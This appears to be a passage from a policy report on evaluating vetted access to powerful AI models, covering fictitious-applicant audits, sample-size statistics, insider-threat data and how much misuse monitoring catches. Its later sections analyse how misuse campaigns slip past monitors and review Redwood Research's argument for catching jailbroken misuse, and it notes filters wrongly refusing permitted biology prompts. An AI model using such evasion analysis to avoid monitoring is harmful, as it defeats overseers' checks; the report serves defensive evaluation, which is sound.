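### Thousands of letters from invented consultants

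The largest test of this kind concerned shell companies, which have no real business but can hold bank accounts and property. International rules require the firms that set them up to collect proof of the owner's identity, so that the police can trace the company to a person. In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether the firms did so. Posing as 21 invented consultants, they made 7,466 approaches by email to 3,773 firms in 182 countries. In each email, they asked what a company would cost and which identity documents the firm needed.

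The researchers varied the customer described in the emails and assigned the versions to firms at random. The control customer came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Sweden or New Zealand. One risky customer worked in government procurement and came from a country with a reputation for corruption. Another worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities and was a citizen of a country associated with terrorism. Other emails mentioned the rules, threatened penalties or offered extra money for confidentiality. Because the assignment was random, a large enough difference in the replies had to come from the emails.

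| Customer (international sample) | Approaches | Firm offered a company without any identity document | Firm demanded certified documents | No reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 1,118 | 8.7% | 18.9% | 44.9% |
| Corruption risk | 429 | 8.9% | 15.2% | 53.6% |
| Terrorism risk | 425 | 5.4% | 15.3% | 58.1% |
| Offer of extra payment | 381 | 6.0% | 14.2% | 49.9% |

In 48% of the replies across the whole study, the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% it asked for none at all. Findley and colleagues used the failure rate to calculate a "Dodgy Shopping Count", the average number of firms a customer would have to approach before one offered an untraceable company. It was about 12 in the international sample and 11 in the United States. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries. *Anonymous shell companies*, a journal article by Allred,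 Findley and colleagues on 1,639 of the firms, reports that those in rich countries also followed the rules less often than those in developing countries.

For anyone designing a vetting test, the most important finding is that the firms were insensitive to risk. Among firms that replied, the share demanding certified documents hardly changed between the control (34%), the corruption risk (33%) and the terrorism risk (37%), and it was 28% for the customer who offered extra money. Measured across all the firms contacted, the share was lower for the risky customers because fewer firms answered them. An evaluator should report both figures, because a firm may ignore an enquiry out of caution or only because it has too much email. To find out which, the researchers sent a harmless enquiry to firms that had never answered. The vast majority ignored that too, so most of the silence had nothing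 to do with risk.

The researchers recorded which documents a firm asked for, but did not send in a forged passport to see whether the firm would detect it. A firm that demanded a certified copy and filed it unread would have counted as compliant.

The researchers repeated the exercise in 2020 and 2021 with about 5,400 approaches, after a decade of stricter rules. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports that the share of approaches that produced an untraceable company went from 8.7% to 10%, while outright refusals rose from 10.5% to 14.5%. The two pools of firms differed, so the change may not be real, but there is no sign of improvement. One of the main reforms in between was the public register of company owners. The law requires owners to declare themselves, but the registers did not require proof, and the British one had an entry for a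 Mr Jesus Christ, resident in Heaven. An AI developer that asks applicants to state their purpose but checks nothing is also relying on unverified declarations.

If an AI developer agreed, an evaluator could copy the design. They would write one base application, change one feature at a time (such as the age of the firm or whether a referee answers), and assign the versions to reviewers at random. A manager who knows about the test would cancel any approval before the account could access the model.

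### Three tests of the same licence

Over about 15 years, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has run three tests of the vetting system for licenses to use radioactive materials. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and most states issue these licenses to companies that use the materials, for instance in gauges for construction sites. The worry is that someone could collect enough material for a "dirty bomb", which uses explosives to spread it.

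For GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2007), investigators registered two companies that existed only on paper and applied for two licences to buy machines containing radioactive material. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved one application in about four weeks without seeing the company's premises. Its guidance listed 12 screening criteria, but an examiner who saw no reason for suspicion could mark any of them "not applicable". The investigators then altered the licence to remove the limit on quantity, and two suppliers offered to sell them the machines. The other application went to a state whose examiners visited every applicant before granting a licence, and GAO withdrew it when they proposed a visit.

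The NRC suspended its licensing programme and tightened the guidance. For GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016), investigators set up three companies and rented an empty office for each, without furnishing it to look like a business. Officials visited all three and refused two of them a licence. The official who visited the third accepted the investigators' assurances without looking closely at the business, and GAO got a licence and commitments from sellers for enough material to reach a more dangerous category. In 2019 the NRC revised its guidance to require officials to visit every unknown applicant and ask about security. GAO considers its recommendation on visits carried out.

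In its next test, GAO bypassed the licensing officials. Starting in 2020, its investigators set up five shell companies with websites and sent sellers counterfeit licences. According to the NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation*, two sellers accepted orders, and a third order failed because the licence was identified as fraudulent. The orders were for quantities one category below the most dangerous, for which a paper licence was enough. For the most dangerous quantities, a seller must confirm the buyer's licence with the regulator. NRC staff reported that GAO had not targeted those quantities because it agreed that the controls on them worked.

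That gap is still open. The NRC's staff proposed a rule to extend the confirmation to the lower category, but the commissioners split two to two in March 2024. The Federal Register (2024) recorded the end of the rulemaking on 2 April. GAO has since suggested that Congress consider ordering the checks. As of March 2026, the NRC had not changed its position.

GAO's sequence, which followed the weakness from the application to the site visit and then to the licence, is a good model for testing an AI programme repeatedly. The last step in an AI programme would be to test anyone who accepts a customer's approval without checking with the developer, such as a cloud reseller that relies on a forwarded approval email. An evaluator can ask each reseller how it confirms an approval, then present one that the developer has already withdrawn.

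Suppliers of synthetic DNA have done worse than the licensing officials. Esvelt (2024), a biologist at MIT, told a Senate committee that in a test approved by the FBI, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped material that good screening should have stopped. EBRC's *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* set out plans for further tests in 2024 and 2025, with customers and orders of varying risk, which would reveal more about why suppliers fail. The think tank IFP reports that it received a sensitive fragment at its shared office from a supplier that asked no questions, but one delivery is not enough to establish whether the failure rate has changed.

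### How many applicants a test needs

If an evaluator submits 30 fictitious applications and the reviewers refuse them all, the true admission rate for such applications could still be about 10%.

If each application has the same chance *p* of success, and the results are independent, the chance that reviewers refuse all *n* is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If they do refuse all *n*, the largest plausible *p*, at 95% confidence, is the value that makes this chance 5%. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is roughly 3 / *n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

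| Applicants, all refused | Admission rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The figure for 10 applicants comes from the exact formula, since the shortcut would give 30%. If one of 30 applicants is admitted, the upper limit rises to about 15%.

Small tests can still be informative when the result is bad. When 36 of 38 suppliers shipped, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate was about 82% to 99%, so no larger sample is needed to see the problem. In 2016, GAO obtained one licence from three applications, which is compatible with any failure rate from about 1% to 91%. That test proved that a bogus company could get a licence and showed how, but it is too small to estimate how often this would happen.

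Whether 10% is acceptable depends on how many times an attacker can try. An attacker with a 10% chance at each attempt has a 52% chance of succeeding at least once in seven independent attempts. Anthropic lets unsuccessful applicants reapply after seven days. The attempts would be far from independent if reviewers remembered an earlier refusal, so a test should include applicants who reapply under a slightly different name. The Dodgy Shopping Count, which is one divided by the success rate, expresses the same idea.

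Thirty copies of one invented firm sent to the same reviewer are also not independent, and amount to little more than one test. If the evaluator splits the 30 into three kinds of applicant, with 10 of each, the limit for each kind is 26%, and pooling the results is misleading if one kind is much harder to spot. The shell-company researchers waited at least three months before approaching a firm again, to make it less likely that the firm would notice.

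Creating 300 convincing fictitious applicants would be very expensive for a programme that asks for as much evidence as Anthropic's Red Team Access. It would be cheaper to insert invented application files into the reviewers' ordinary queue, with the developer's help. Reviewers could process hundreds of these in a few months. The files would test how well reviewers read the evidence and notice contradictions, but much of what reviewers look up elsewhere would also have to be invented. A sensible evaluation might combine 300 files with a dozen complete fictitious firms and report the two results separately.

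### What a fictitious applicant cannot do

GAO may lawfully deceive licensing officials because Congress has given it the power to investigate. According to the NRC, anyone else who obtained a licence under false pretences would be breaking the law. Esvelt's team went to the FBI before its test. An evaluator of an AI programme can get the developer's permission to deceive its reviewers, but that permission does not cover forging a passport, using a stranger's identity or bribing a referee, all of which real attackers can do.

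A lawful test therefore probably underestimates how often a well-resourced attacker would be admitted. It may overestimate the rate for an ordinary attacker, who knows less about the process than a professional tester. The test report should list the methods the testers had available and those they ruled out, so that readers know which attackers the rate describes. Some of the missing methods can be tested in other ways. For example, Persona or a competitor could make specimen forgeries and measure how often its own software accepts them, without anyone presenting one to a live service.

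Attackers can also avoid the application by recruiting or impersonating someone the developer has already approved. A recruited penetration tester has a real passport, a real employer and real references, so even perfect vetting would admit them. Evaluators can't simulate this with an invented applicant, because reviewers are trying to detect invented details. Impersonation is easier to test. The hardware passkey is meant to prevent it, and the evaluator can try to sign in to a volunteer's account or ask support staff to replace a "lost" key. People who turn to misuse after admission are a subject for research on insiders, and measuring the combined effect of vetting, filters and monitoring requires testing all the controls together.

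Tests with fictitious applicants also can't measure deterrence, since the tester applies regardless. The National Research Council thought that polygraph screening, though bad at catching spies, probably deterred some violations and some unsuitable applicants because people believed that it worked. Identity checks may deter people for the same reason. The Council also warned that belief in a screening method can lead managers to relax their other precautions.

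### Measuring wrongful refusals

Most published discussion of these programmes is about the attackers they might admit. But when few applicants are attackers, nearly all the people refused will be honest, and some groups will be refused more often than others.

Independent researchers are at a disadvantage because the Red tiers at both OpenAI and Anthropic accept only organisations, so a person working alone cannot apply, however good their record. For people in poorer countries, each requirement adds a little difficulty: a document that the verification software recognises, a business registry that reviewers can search from abroad, certificates with fees in dollars, and a physical key. Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* notes special prices on two keys from Yubico, but Yubico extended the offer to more countries only on 1 September, the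 day the key requirement took effect (Yubico, 2026). OpenAI is also tightening its restrictions on jurisdictions it considers high-risk, according to the FIDO Alliance.

Nationality is a poor substitute for evidence about a person. Suppose applicants from one country are twice as likely as others to intend harm, 0.2% against 0.1%. A developer that refuses them all will turn away 499 people who intend no harm for every one who does. The polygraph committee raised a related concern, that truthful members of stigmatised groups may react to the test as liars are expected to. An overall false-positive rate can hide a much higher rate for a particular group.

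Developers could measure this with the same methods they use to look for attackers. The simplest is a paired application, in which the evaluator writes a strong, honest application, makes a second version that differs only in country or affiliation, and randomly assigns the versions to different reviewers. Detecting a drop in the approval rate from 70% to 60% with reasonable confidence takes about 350 applications in each group, which is feasible with invented applications. Tests with real volunteers who apply under their own names are smaller and slower, but they also reveal problems with documents, keys and payments that tests with invented applications miss.

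A second method is to take a random sample of past refusals and investigate each one thoroughly, including by calling employers and clients. The share of these applicants who turn out to be honest and qualified estimates the share of all refusals that were wrong. To get a false-positive rate, the developer multiplies this share by the number of refusals and divides by the number of honest applicants, which is close to the total number of applicants when few are dishonest. Appeals are a bad substitute for the random sample because people who appeal tend to have time, good English and a contact at the company.

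Neither method counts people who gave up. A developer can see how many applicants from each country started the form, failed the document check, never registered a key or stopped answering questions. If half of the applicants in one country drop out at the document check and only a tenth do elsewhere, that is a reason to suspect the software before the applicants. People who read the requirements and never applied leave no record, and only a survey of security researchers or biologists would find them.

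The harm from wrongly denying someone access depends on what they lose by staying on the public version. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to measure part of that loss in biology. It contains 542 test prompts, written with the help of specialists and sorted by risk. Under its scheme, models should refuse 249 of the prompts for nearly everyone, answer 149 only for verified researchers, and answer the remaining 144 for anybody. An evaluator can run the 149 from an ordinary account and again from an approved one. The difference in the share answered is roughly what a biologist loses when reviewers wrongly deny them access. Any refusals among the 144 are a loss that the public filter imposes on everyone, and correcting the vetting would not necessarily remove it.

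## What insider-threat data can and cannot show

A test with fictitious applicants measures how often a malicious applicant gets in, but not how often an honest user later turns to misuse, makes a mistake or loses a key. For that, an evaluator needs the number of misuse cases per user-year, where one user-year is one person with access for one year.

The AI access programmes of 2026 are too new to show how often people who pass a check later do harm. OpenAI's began in February and Project Glasswing in April, so neither has a full year of records. Employers, counterintelligence agencies and laboratory regulators have decades of records on such cases, but most of these records leave out everyone else who had access, so they can't be used to calculate a rate.

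### Malice, carelessness and stolen credentials

*Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021) defines an insider threat as the potential for someone who has or had authorised access to harm the organisation, "either maliciously or unintentionally". This definition covers a saboteur and an employee who emails a file to the wrong address. It leaves out an outsider who signs in with an employee's stolen password, although that outsider may look just like the employee in the logs.

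| Who causes the harm | Example in a vetted AI programme | Controls most likely to help |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious user | A penetration tester attacks a company that never hired them | Vetting, monitoring, revocation |
| Careless user | A tester leaves an API key in public code | Safe defaults, narrow permissions, training |
| Outsider with a user's credentials | A thief uses the tester's key | Hardware passkeys, keys that expire quickly |

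Passkeys do nothing about the first row, and better vetting does little about the second, because an honest applicant with excellent references can still leak a key.

Some cases fit none of the rows. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) describes the theft of £26 million from the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland in 2004. The vault opened only if two managers worked together, so the thieves took two managers' families hostage. Prosecutors later charged one of the managers as a willing participant, but a court acquitted him. An AI customer coerced in this way would pass every identity check, and an investigator might struggle afterwards to classify the case.

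### Lists of people who were caught

The largest collection of insider cases belongs to CERT, a cybersecurity group at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The collection held more than 700 cases when the institute published its *Common Sense Guide to Mitigating Insider Threats, Fourth Edition* in 2012, and more than 3,000 by the 2021 edition. It includes only incidents in which a court convicted the perpetrator or found them liable. The statistics in the university's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2017) are narrower still. They cover cases of malicious insiders in the United States, mostly from federal criminal courts, and exclude those that were dismissed or settled.

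A company that quietly fires someone adds nothing to CERT's collection. Gardner and colleagues cite a 2019 survey by the Ponemon Institute in which 60% of organisations had at least 20 insider incidents a year. The survey covered much more than crimes, but 100 such organisations would have at least 2,000 incidents in one year, two-thirds of the number CERT collected in two decades.

The collection is more useful for learning how insider cases happen. The most common stresses that preceded them were termination (375 incidents) and resignation (245). These counts cannot show how dangerous departing employees are, because nobody counted the people who left and did no harm. They still justify cancelling access on the day someone leaves, which takes little effort. In an AI programme the customer's administrator usually has to do this, so an evaluator could ask a few customers for the names of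 people who left recently and check whether their accounts still work.

Espionage cases have the same gap. PERSEREC, a US Defense Department research centre, has compiled them from public sources for 30 years. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) analyses 209 people, including some who defected or died before trial. Of the 67 who began spying in 1990 or later, 29 held no security clearance at the time and one person's status is unknown. The other 37, about 1.4 a year, had passed vetting.

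Turning this into a rate requires the number of people with clearances, which the study does not give. If that number averaged three million, an assumption made only for scale, about one cleared person in two million began spying each year and was later found out. This very low rate excludes undetected spies.

Discovering a spy can take decades. Cuba recruited Marta Velazquez in 1983, and her indictment became public in 2013. The 2008 edition of the study covered 173 people, and some of the 36 added since had begun spying long before that edition appeared. Counts for recent years are therefore too low when published and rise later.

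The delay also weakens a finding that Herbig calls heartening for counterespionage. The share of spies who lasted five years or more fell from 37% among those who began before 1980 to 26% among those who began in the 1980s and 18% among those who began since 1990. But someone who began in 2012 could not have spied for five years by 2015, and the most successful recent spies may still be undiscovered. An AI developer that reports ever shorter times to detection could be misled for the same reason. It should follow each year's new users for the same length of time before comparing the groups.

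The espionage cases also show how people without access get it from those who have it. Of the 62 offenders since 1947 who had no clearance when they began, 21 worked with an accomplice who could see classified material. The equivalent in an AI programme is an approved user who puts a friend's questions to the model. No one steals credentials, and the passkey works as intended.

### Shares of breaches are not rates

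Commercial reports on data breaches cover far more incidents. Verizon's 2026 breach report analyses more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries, according to ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026). Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that attackers began 31% of breaches by exploiting a software flaw and that third parties were involved in 48%. According to eSecurity Planet's *2026 Verizon DBIR*, attackers began 13% of breaches by abusing credentials, and human actions contributed to 62%.

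That 62% also includes people whom outsiders tricked, so it doesn't measure how many employees turn against their employer. The 2017 US State of Cybercrime Survey, which Gardner and colleagues helped run through their institute, gives a closer figure, though an old one. It attributed 20% of electronic crime events to known or suspected insiders.

The share of breaches caused by insiders, even if measured perfectly, cannot be converted into a rate per employee. Suppose insiders cause 20 breaches a year and outsiders cause 80. If outsiders then cause 180 and insiders still cause 20, the insiders' share falls from 20% to 10%, though employees are no more trustworthy than before. Breach shares are more useful for setting priorities. The 13% for credentials is a good reason to require passkeys, even from users whose honesty nobody doubts.

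### A population that someone has counted

The Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates US laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens and toxins, publishes incidents and the number of people with access. There were 8,902 people with approval at the end of 2024. An FBI unit had checked each of them against electronic records. Approval lasts three years.

That year the check excluded 18 people, within the usual range of 10 to 30. Seven were in the country unlawfully, six had a serious criminal conviction, three were unlawful drug users, one was under indictment and one had a disqualifying mental-health ruling. Four appealed unsuccessfully. A disqualifying record is not evidence that someone intends to spread disease, so this figure cannot serve as a base rate of malicious applicants.

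| Reports in 2024 | Number | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Thefts | 0 | |
| Losses | 9 | Eight were record-keeping problems; one laboratory recovered the material |
| Releases | 273 | None led to illness; 83 came from registered laboratories |

A release is an exposure of staff or an escape from the primary containment, for instance through a spill or a needlestick. Most of the reports came from places that are not registered with the programme, such as hospital laboratories that identify a pathogen in a patient's sample. So only the 83 reports from registered laboratories can sensibly be compared with the 8,902 approved people, which gives about nine reports per 1,000 people in a year. Some of those 83 reports were of equipment failures that more care would not have prevented.

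The same population reported no thefts. If AI programmes are similar, careless incidents will far outnumber malicious ones, and a developer with thousands of vetted users and no recorded careless incidents is probably failing to record them.

If we treat the 8,902 people as 8,902 user-years, the rule of three gives an upper limit for reported theft of about 0.034% a year, or three cases among 8,902 people in a year. The limit for actual theft is higher because microbes multiply, so a complete set of vials is weak evidence that nobody has taken a sample. Misuse of an AI model is even harder to detect, because nothing goes missing when a user misuses an answer.

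### The case outside all three collections

In autumn 2001 someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to US journalists and politicians. At least 22 people contracted anthrax, and five died. The National Academies' *Issues Related to Personnel Reliability* recounts that in July 2008 the FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a longtime employee of the US Army's infectious-disease institute. Ivins died before any trial. Bunn and Sagan accept the attribution on the "best available evidence".

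This attack falls outside all three collections. CERT requires a conviction or a finding of liability, PERSEREC covers espionage, and the Federal Select Agent Program began in 2003. An evaluator who relied on them would miss the kind of event that laboratory regulators most want to prevent. An estimate of misuse should also separate cases by severity before counting them, so that an attack like this doesn't get the same weight as a leaked password.

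Ivins is hard to classify even by motive. Bunn and Sagan think he wanted to revive interest in anthrax research, including his own, and did not mean to kill. They discuss him among insiders without conscious malice, but concede that his judgment was so bad that he may not fit there. An AI developer needs the same controls for a researcher who creates something dangerous to prove that the danger is real as for one who intends harm, and the first will probably look more trustworthy.

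There had been warnings about Ivins. NTI's *Risky Business* reports that therapists who had seen him believed him capable of the attacks, and that on clearance forms he had put question marks beside questions about depression and multiple personality disorder. Bunn and Sagan describe similar warnings in other cases. The army psychiatrist Nidal Hasan defended suicide bombers to colleagues for years before he killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009, yet all his official evaluations were positive. Bunn and Sagan also cite a study of computer sabotage in which 97% of the saboteurs had worried a supervisor or co-worker beforehand.

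The study examined only saboteurs, so the 97% figure does not mean that people who worry their colleagues are likely to become saboteurs. Many harmless employees also worry their colleagues. Bunn and Sagan likewise chose their cases because something had gone badly wrong. Their guide is good evidence that a particular failure can happen, and it gives testers ideas to try, but it was not meant to measure how often such failures happen.

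### What a clean record is worth

Suppose an AI developer has 2,000 vetted user-years behind it and knows of no misuse. The rule of three then gives an upper limit for the rate of misuse, at 95% confidence, of

3 / 2,000 = 0.15% a year.

At that rate, 10,000 users would produce 15 cases a year, though the true number could be zero.

The calculation assumes that the developer would have noticed every case. If the developer notices only a share *q* of cases, the limit becomes 3 / (2,000*q*). When *q* is one in five, the limit is 0.75%, or 75 cases a year among 10,000 users. The table also gives the limits for a developer that has noticed one or two cases.

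| Cases noticed in 2,000 user-years | Upper limit per 10,000 users a year, if every case is noticed | Upper limit if one case in five is noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 75 |
| 1 | 24 | 119 |
| 2 | 31 | 157 |

Improving detection may therefore make a programme look worse even though its users behave exactly as before, so an auditor who rewards a developer for having no recorded cases may be rewarding poor monitoring. A developer that notices every case and has found two has a limit of 31, lower than the 75 for a developer that notices a fifth of cases and has found none.

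The clean record contains no information about *q*. At the Y-12 nuclear site in Tennessee, a new intrusion detection system produced ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the guards apparently grew tired of checking them. Bunn and Sagan recount that in 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters crossed four fences and reached a building that held weapons-grade uranium. A developer has to measure *q* by testing its monitoring with planted cases.

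The 2,000 user-years may also be less informative than they look. Suppose they came from 40 firms, each with 50 users who had access for one year. The developer would have a reasonable sample for estimating misuse by individuals acting alone, but only 40 firm-years for estimating misuse by firms that were dishonest from the start. The upper limit on such misuse by firms would be about 7.5% of firms a year.

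Total user-years don't show how long each person has had access. Eight thousand people with three months' access each also make 2,000 user-years, but three months is little time for much to change in their lives. Leonid Smirnov had worked at a Russian nuclear plant for many years before he stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 1992. Half of the American spies who began in 1990 or later were at least 40 years old. If misuse tends to come late, a new programme's record covers the safest period. The developer should report the rate separately for each year after admission and repeat its checks, as the pathogen laboratories do every three years.

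### Invented insiders

Because real cases are scarce and employers rarely share their logs, CERT also publishes a synthetic dataset that simulates an imaginary company's records of sign-ins, emails, web visits, file copying and removable drive use. A few of the simulated employees follow a scripted scenario. In one scenario, an employee starts working after hours, copies data to a removable drive, uploads it to a leak site and soon leaves the company.

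Researchers who train detectors on the dataset often report detection rates above 90%. There is good reason to doubt that these rates would hold for AI customers. Gardner and colleagues, who work at the institute that produced the dataset, describe validity as a general limitation of synthetic data and consider collections of real incidents among the most reliable sources available.

One problem is the base rate, the share of users who are malicious. Release 4.2, a widely used version of the dataset, simulates a company with 1,000 employees, 70 of them malicious. Suppose a detector catches 90% of malicious users and wrongly flags 1% of the others. In the simulated company, it would flag 63 malicious employees and about nine innocent ones, so 87% of its flags would be right. Among 10,000 AI customers, 15 of them malicious, the same detector would flag about 14 malicious users and 100 innocent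 ones, so only 12% of its flags would be right. A low base rate also made the polygraph a poor screen for spies.

A later version, release 6.2, has a more realistic five insiders among 4,000 employees. But with so few insiders, a detector that finds all five could still have a true detection rate as low as about 55%.

The dataset would still be unrealistic after correcting for the base rate. A detector can score well by learning the plots its designers wrote, especially if the same plots appear in the training and test data. A fairer test would leave one plot out of training and measure whether the detector finds it. Most of the dataset's signals are also absent from an AI service. The developer cannot see a customer's removable drives, and after-hours activity means little when customers are spread across time zones. The developer mainly sees requests and answers, which can look alike for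 an authorised attack and a criminal one.

### How far customers resemble employees

An employer can observe its staff far more closely than an AI developer can observe its customers. It has managers, personnel files and door records, and colleagues often notice when someone becomes angry or frightened. Some saboteurs had worried the people who worked beside them. An AI customer may be on another continent and never speak to anyone at the developer. If the customer's colleagues notice something, the developer will not learn of it unless the contract requires their firm to report it.

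The developer has one advantage that few employers have. On a route with full retention, it holds a complete record of what the customer asked the model to do. But the record covers only that part of the customer's work, so it will look ordinary if the customer does the harmful part elsewhere.

Malicious employees and malicious AI customers also differ in their motives. Disgruntled employees usually harm the organisation that upset them, so an employer can reduce the risk by treating people better. An AI customer who attacks a hospital has no quarrel with the developer. Most people apply for a job because they need work, but some people will apply to a vetted AI programme because they want what the filters block. The malicious share is therefore probably higher among AI applicants than among job applicants, though vetting removes some of the difference.

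Insider-threat data is also hard to compare with AI misuse data because the two may count different units. A clearance or a laboratory approval belongs to a named person, whereas an AI developer may approve a whole organisation at once. A customer that builds the model into its own product may also bring in thousands of people whom the developer cannot name, so "no misuse among 200 customers" could describe 200 people or 200,000. A developer should publish separate counts of organisations, named users and active users, and leave out accounts that nobody has used, because they add user-years without adding opportunities for misuse.

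There is little direct evidence from AI. The closest is Anthropic's scan of its 50,000 contractors' conversations, which found no clearly concerning misuse, but the contractors were paid to talk to the model and Anthropic had not vetted them.

### Using the data as a rough prior

Using the older insider-threat data cautiously is better than ignoring them. Any decision about access depends on an assumption about how many users will turn to misuse, and an evaluator who writes down no number has usually assumed that it is close to zero. The older records at least give evaluators and their critics a basis for debating that assumption.

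Bayesian statistics, which revises a starting belief (a prior) in the light of evidence, provides a simple way to do this. The evaluator expresses the prior as an imaginary record of one case in *T* user-years. After *n* real user-years without a known case, when the developer notices a share *q* of cases, the expected rate becomes

1 / (*T* + *qn*).

The reported-theft limit from the pathogen laboratories was 3.4 cases per 10,000 people a year, so a starting belief of two cases is reasonable for serious, deliberate misuse. Because the analogy fits poorly, the evaluator should also try beliefs ten times higher and ten times lower. The table shows each belief after updating on 2,000 clean user-years.

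| Starting belief, cases per 10,000 users a year | Revised belief, if every case is noticed | Revised belief, if one case in five is noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 11 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 0.2 | 0.19 | 0.2 |

If the monitoring works, a record of no cases in 2,000 user-years should greatly lower a pessimist's estimate of the risk, but it barely changes the estimate of an optimist, who already expected no cases. In the bottom row, the final estimate comes almost entirely from the starting belief, so a developer that presents such a figure as a finding about its own users is largely reporting its own assumption.

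Careless incidents need a separate prior. The laboratories' figure of nine release reports per 1,000 people is a weak starting point, because spilling a culture has little in common with leaking a key. The developer should be able to replace it with its own data within a year, since at a rate of 1% a year, 2,000 user-years would produce about 20 incidents, provided staff and customers report them.

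For serious misuse, the borrowed figure will matter for much longer, so the evaluator should check whether the decision depends on it. If the developer would grant the same access whether it expected 0.2 or 11 cases a year, the disagreement about the prior doesn't need to be settled yet. If it would refuse access at 11, the quickest next step is to measure what share of cases the monitoring catches, because raising that share from one in five to nearly all would cut the pessimist's estimate from 11 to about four without another year of user data.

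## Measuring what monitoring catches

The value of a clean record depends on how much misuse the developer would have noticed. To measure that, an evaluator has to follow cases of misuse through every step of monitoring, because a case can be lost at any step.

### From a logged request to a decision

Monitoring starts with a log of requests. Software scores them and flags the suspicious ones. There are usually too many flags to read, so the developer ranks them and reviewers work down from the top. The reviewers decide whether the user broke the rules and whether to do nothing, warn the user, ban them or report them to the police.

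OpenAI went through these steps in June 2025 with a ChatGPT user in Canada. An automated system detected the account and human reviewers examined it, according to a letter from the company's vice president of global policy to a Canadian minister (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police, because the reviewers saw no credible and imminent planning of violence. Police allege that about eight months later the user killed eight people in the town of Tumbler Ridge (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting*, 2026). OpenAI found the user's second account only after their name became public.

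A test that only checked whether misuse was flagged would have counted this case as a success. An evaluator should instead plant cases of misuse and record how far each one gets through the monitoring process. The table shows invented results for 200 planted cases.

| Step | Cases remaining | Share passing this step |
|---|---|---|
| Testers plant the case | 200 | |
| The log contains it | 196 | 98% |
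| Software flags it | 140 | 71% |
| It ranks high enough for a reviewer to read | 90 | 64% |
| The reviewer recognises it as misuse | 72 | 80% |
| The developer takes the right action | 68 | 94% |

This developer deals properly with 34% of the cases, less than half the share that its software flags. The flagging step loses the most cases, 56, but ranking loses a larger share of the cases that reach it (36%, against 29% for flagging). If reviewers read every flag and did equally well on the extra ones, the developer would deal properly with about 106 cases, or 53%, using the same software.

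The evaluator also needs the number of false flags per reviewer, because people have to read every flag. A service that handles ten million requests a day and flags 0.1% of them produces 10,000 flags a day. If each reviewer can read 200 flags a day, the service needs 50 reviewers. Misuse is rare, so nearly all the flags will be false. Reviewers who see hundreds of false flags for each real case may become careless, and the evaluator can plant test cases to check whether they miss more on busy days.

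Evaluators should measure both the number of harmful requests before detection and the time to detection, because a program can send thousands of requests in an hour. Both measures should include the cases that nobody detected. Otherwise, the average improves when the monitor stops catching the slow cases. A median over all planted cases avoids this problem, but a developer that catches only 34% of them has no median time to detection, and its report should say so. Evaluators need to measure the delay between detection and a ban separately.

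### Forty requests

A monitor that misses most harmful requests can still catch most misusers, provided they need many requests. Suppose it notices each harmful request with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that it misses all *n* requests is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If monitoring has a 5% chance (*p*) of catching each request, independently of the others, someone who makes 40 requests (*n*) has a 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%, chance of escaping notice. Someone who needs only one request has a 95% chance.

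The weak point is the assumption that each request has an independent chance of being noticed. A classifier or reviewer that misses one request on an unfamiliar subject will probably miss the next one too. The table compares three monitors, each of which notices 5% of requests on average when every misuser sends one.

| Harmful requests needed | Chance of finishing unseen if the monitor notices 5% of every misuser's requests | If it notices 10% for half of misusers and none for the rest | If it notices 50% for one misuser in ten and none for the rest |
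|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 10 | 60% | 67% | 90% |
| 40 | 13% | 51% | 90% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 50% | 90% |

With the second monitor, someone who has sent 40 requests undetected almost certainly belongs to the half it cannot detect, so its chance of detecting their next request is about 0.15% rather than 5%. In general, if some misusers are more visible than others, more of them escape detection than the formula predicts from their average visibility.

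A monitor can do better than the formula if it connects a user's requests, so that the first nine make the tenth look more suspicious. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) therefore proposes measuring detectability across a user's separate requests rather than in each request alone.

Testers could not distinguish the three monitors in the table by sending one request each. They should plant whole campaigns and plot the share still undetected after each request. If the requests are independent and equally visible, that share keeps falling by 5% per request. If it levels off at 50%, the monitor cannot detect half of the campaigns.

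### Redwood Research's argument

In *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* (2024), the AI safety organisation Redwood Research argued that a developer could manage catastrophic misuse even if people could jailbreak its models, because each request gives the developer another chance to detect misuse. Redwood Research assumed that a would-be bioterrorist without top expertise would need at least hundreds of answers, and that one detection is enough to stop them.

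Redwood proposed removing dangerous biology from the ordinary model's training data and offering a separate model to customers who need it. These customers would submit identification, such as a passport, and pay perhaps five times the usual price. Several different monitoring models would check the traffic, and specialists would read the most suspicious queries, perhaps 1%, plus some chosen at random. Anyone caught seeking help with bioterrorism would be permanently banned and referred to the FBI. Anyone who attempted a jailbreak would also be permanently banned.

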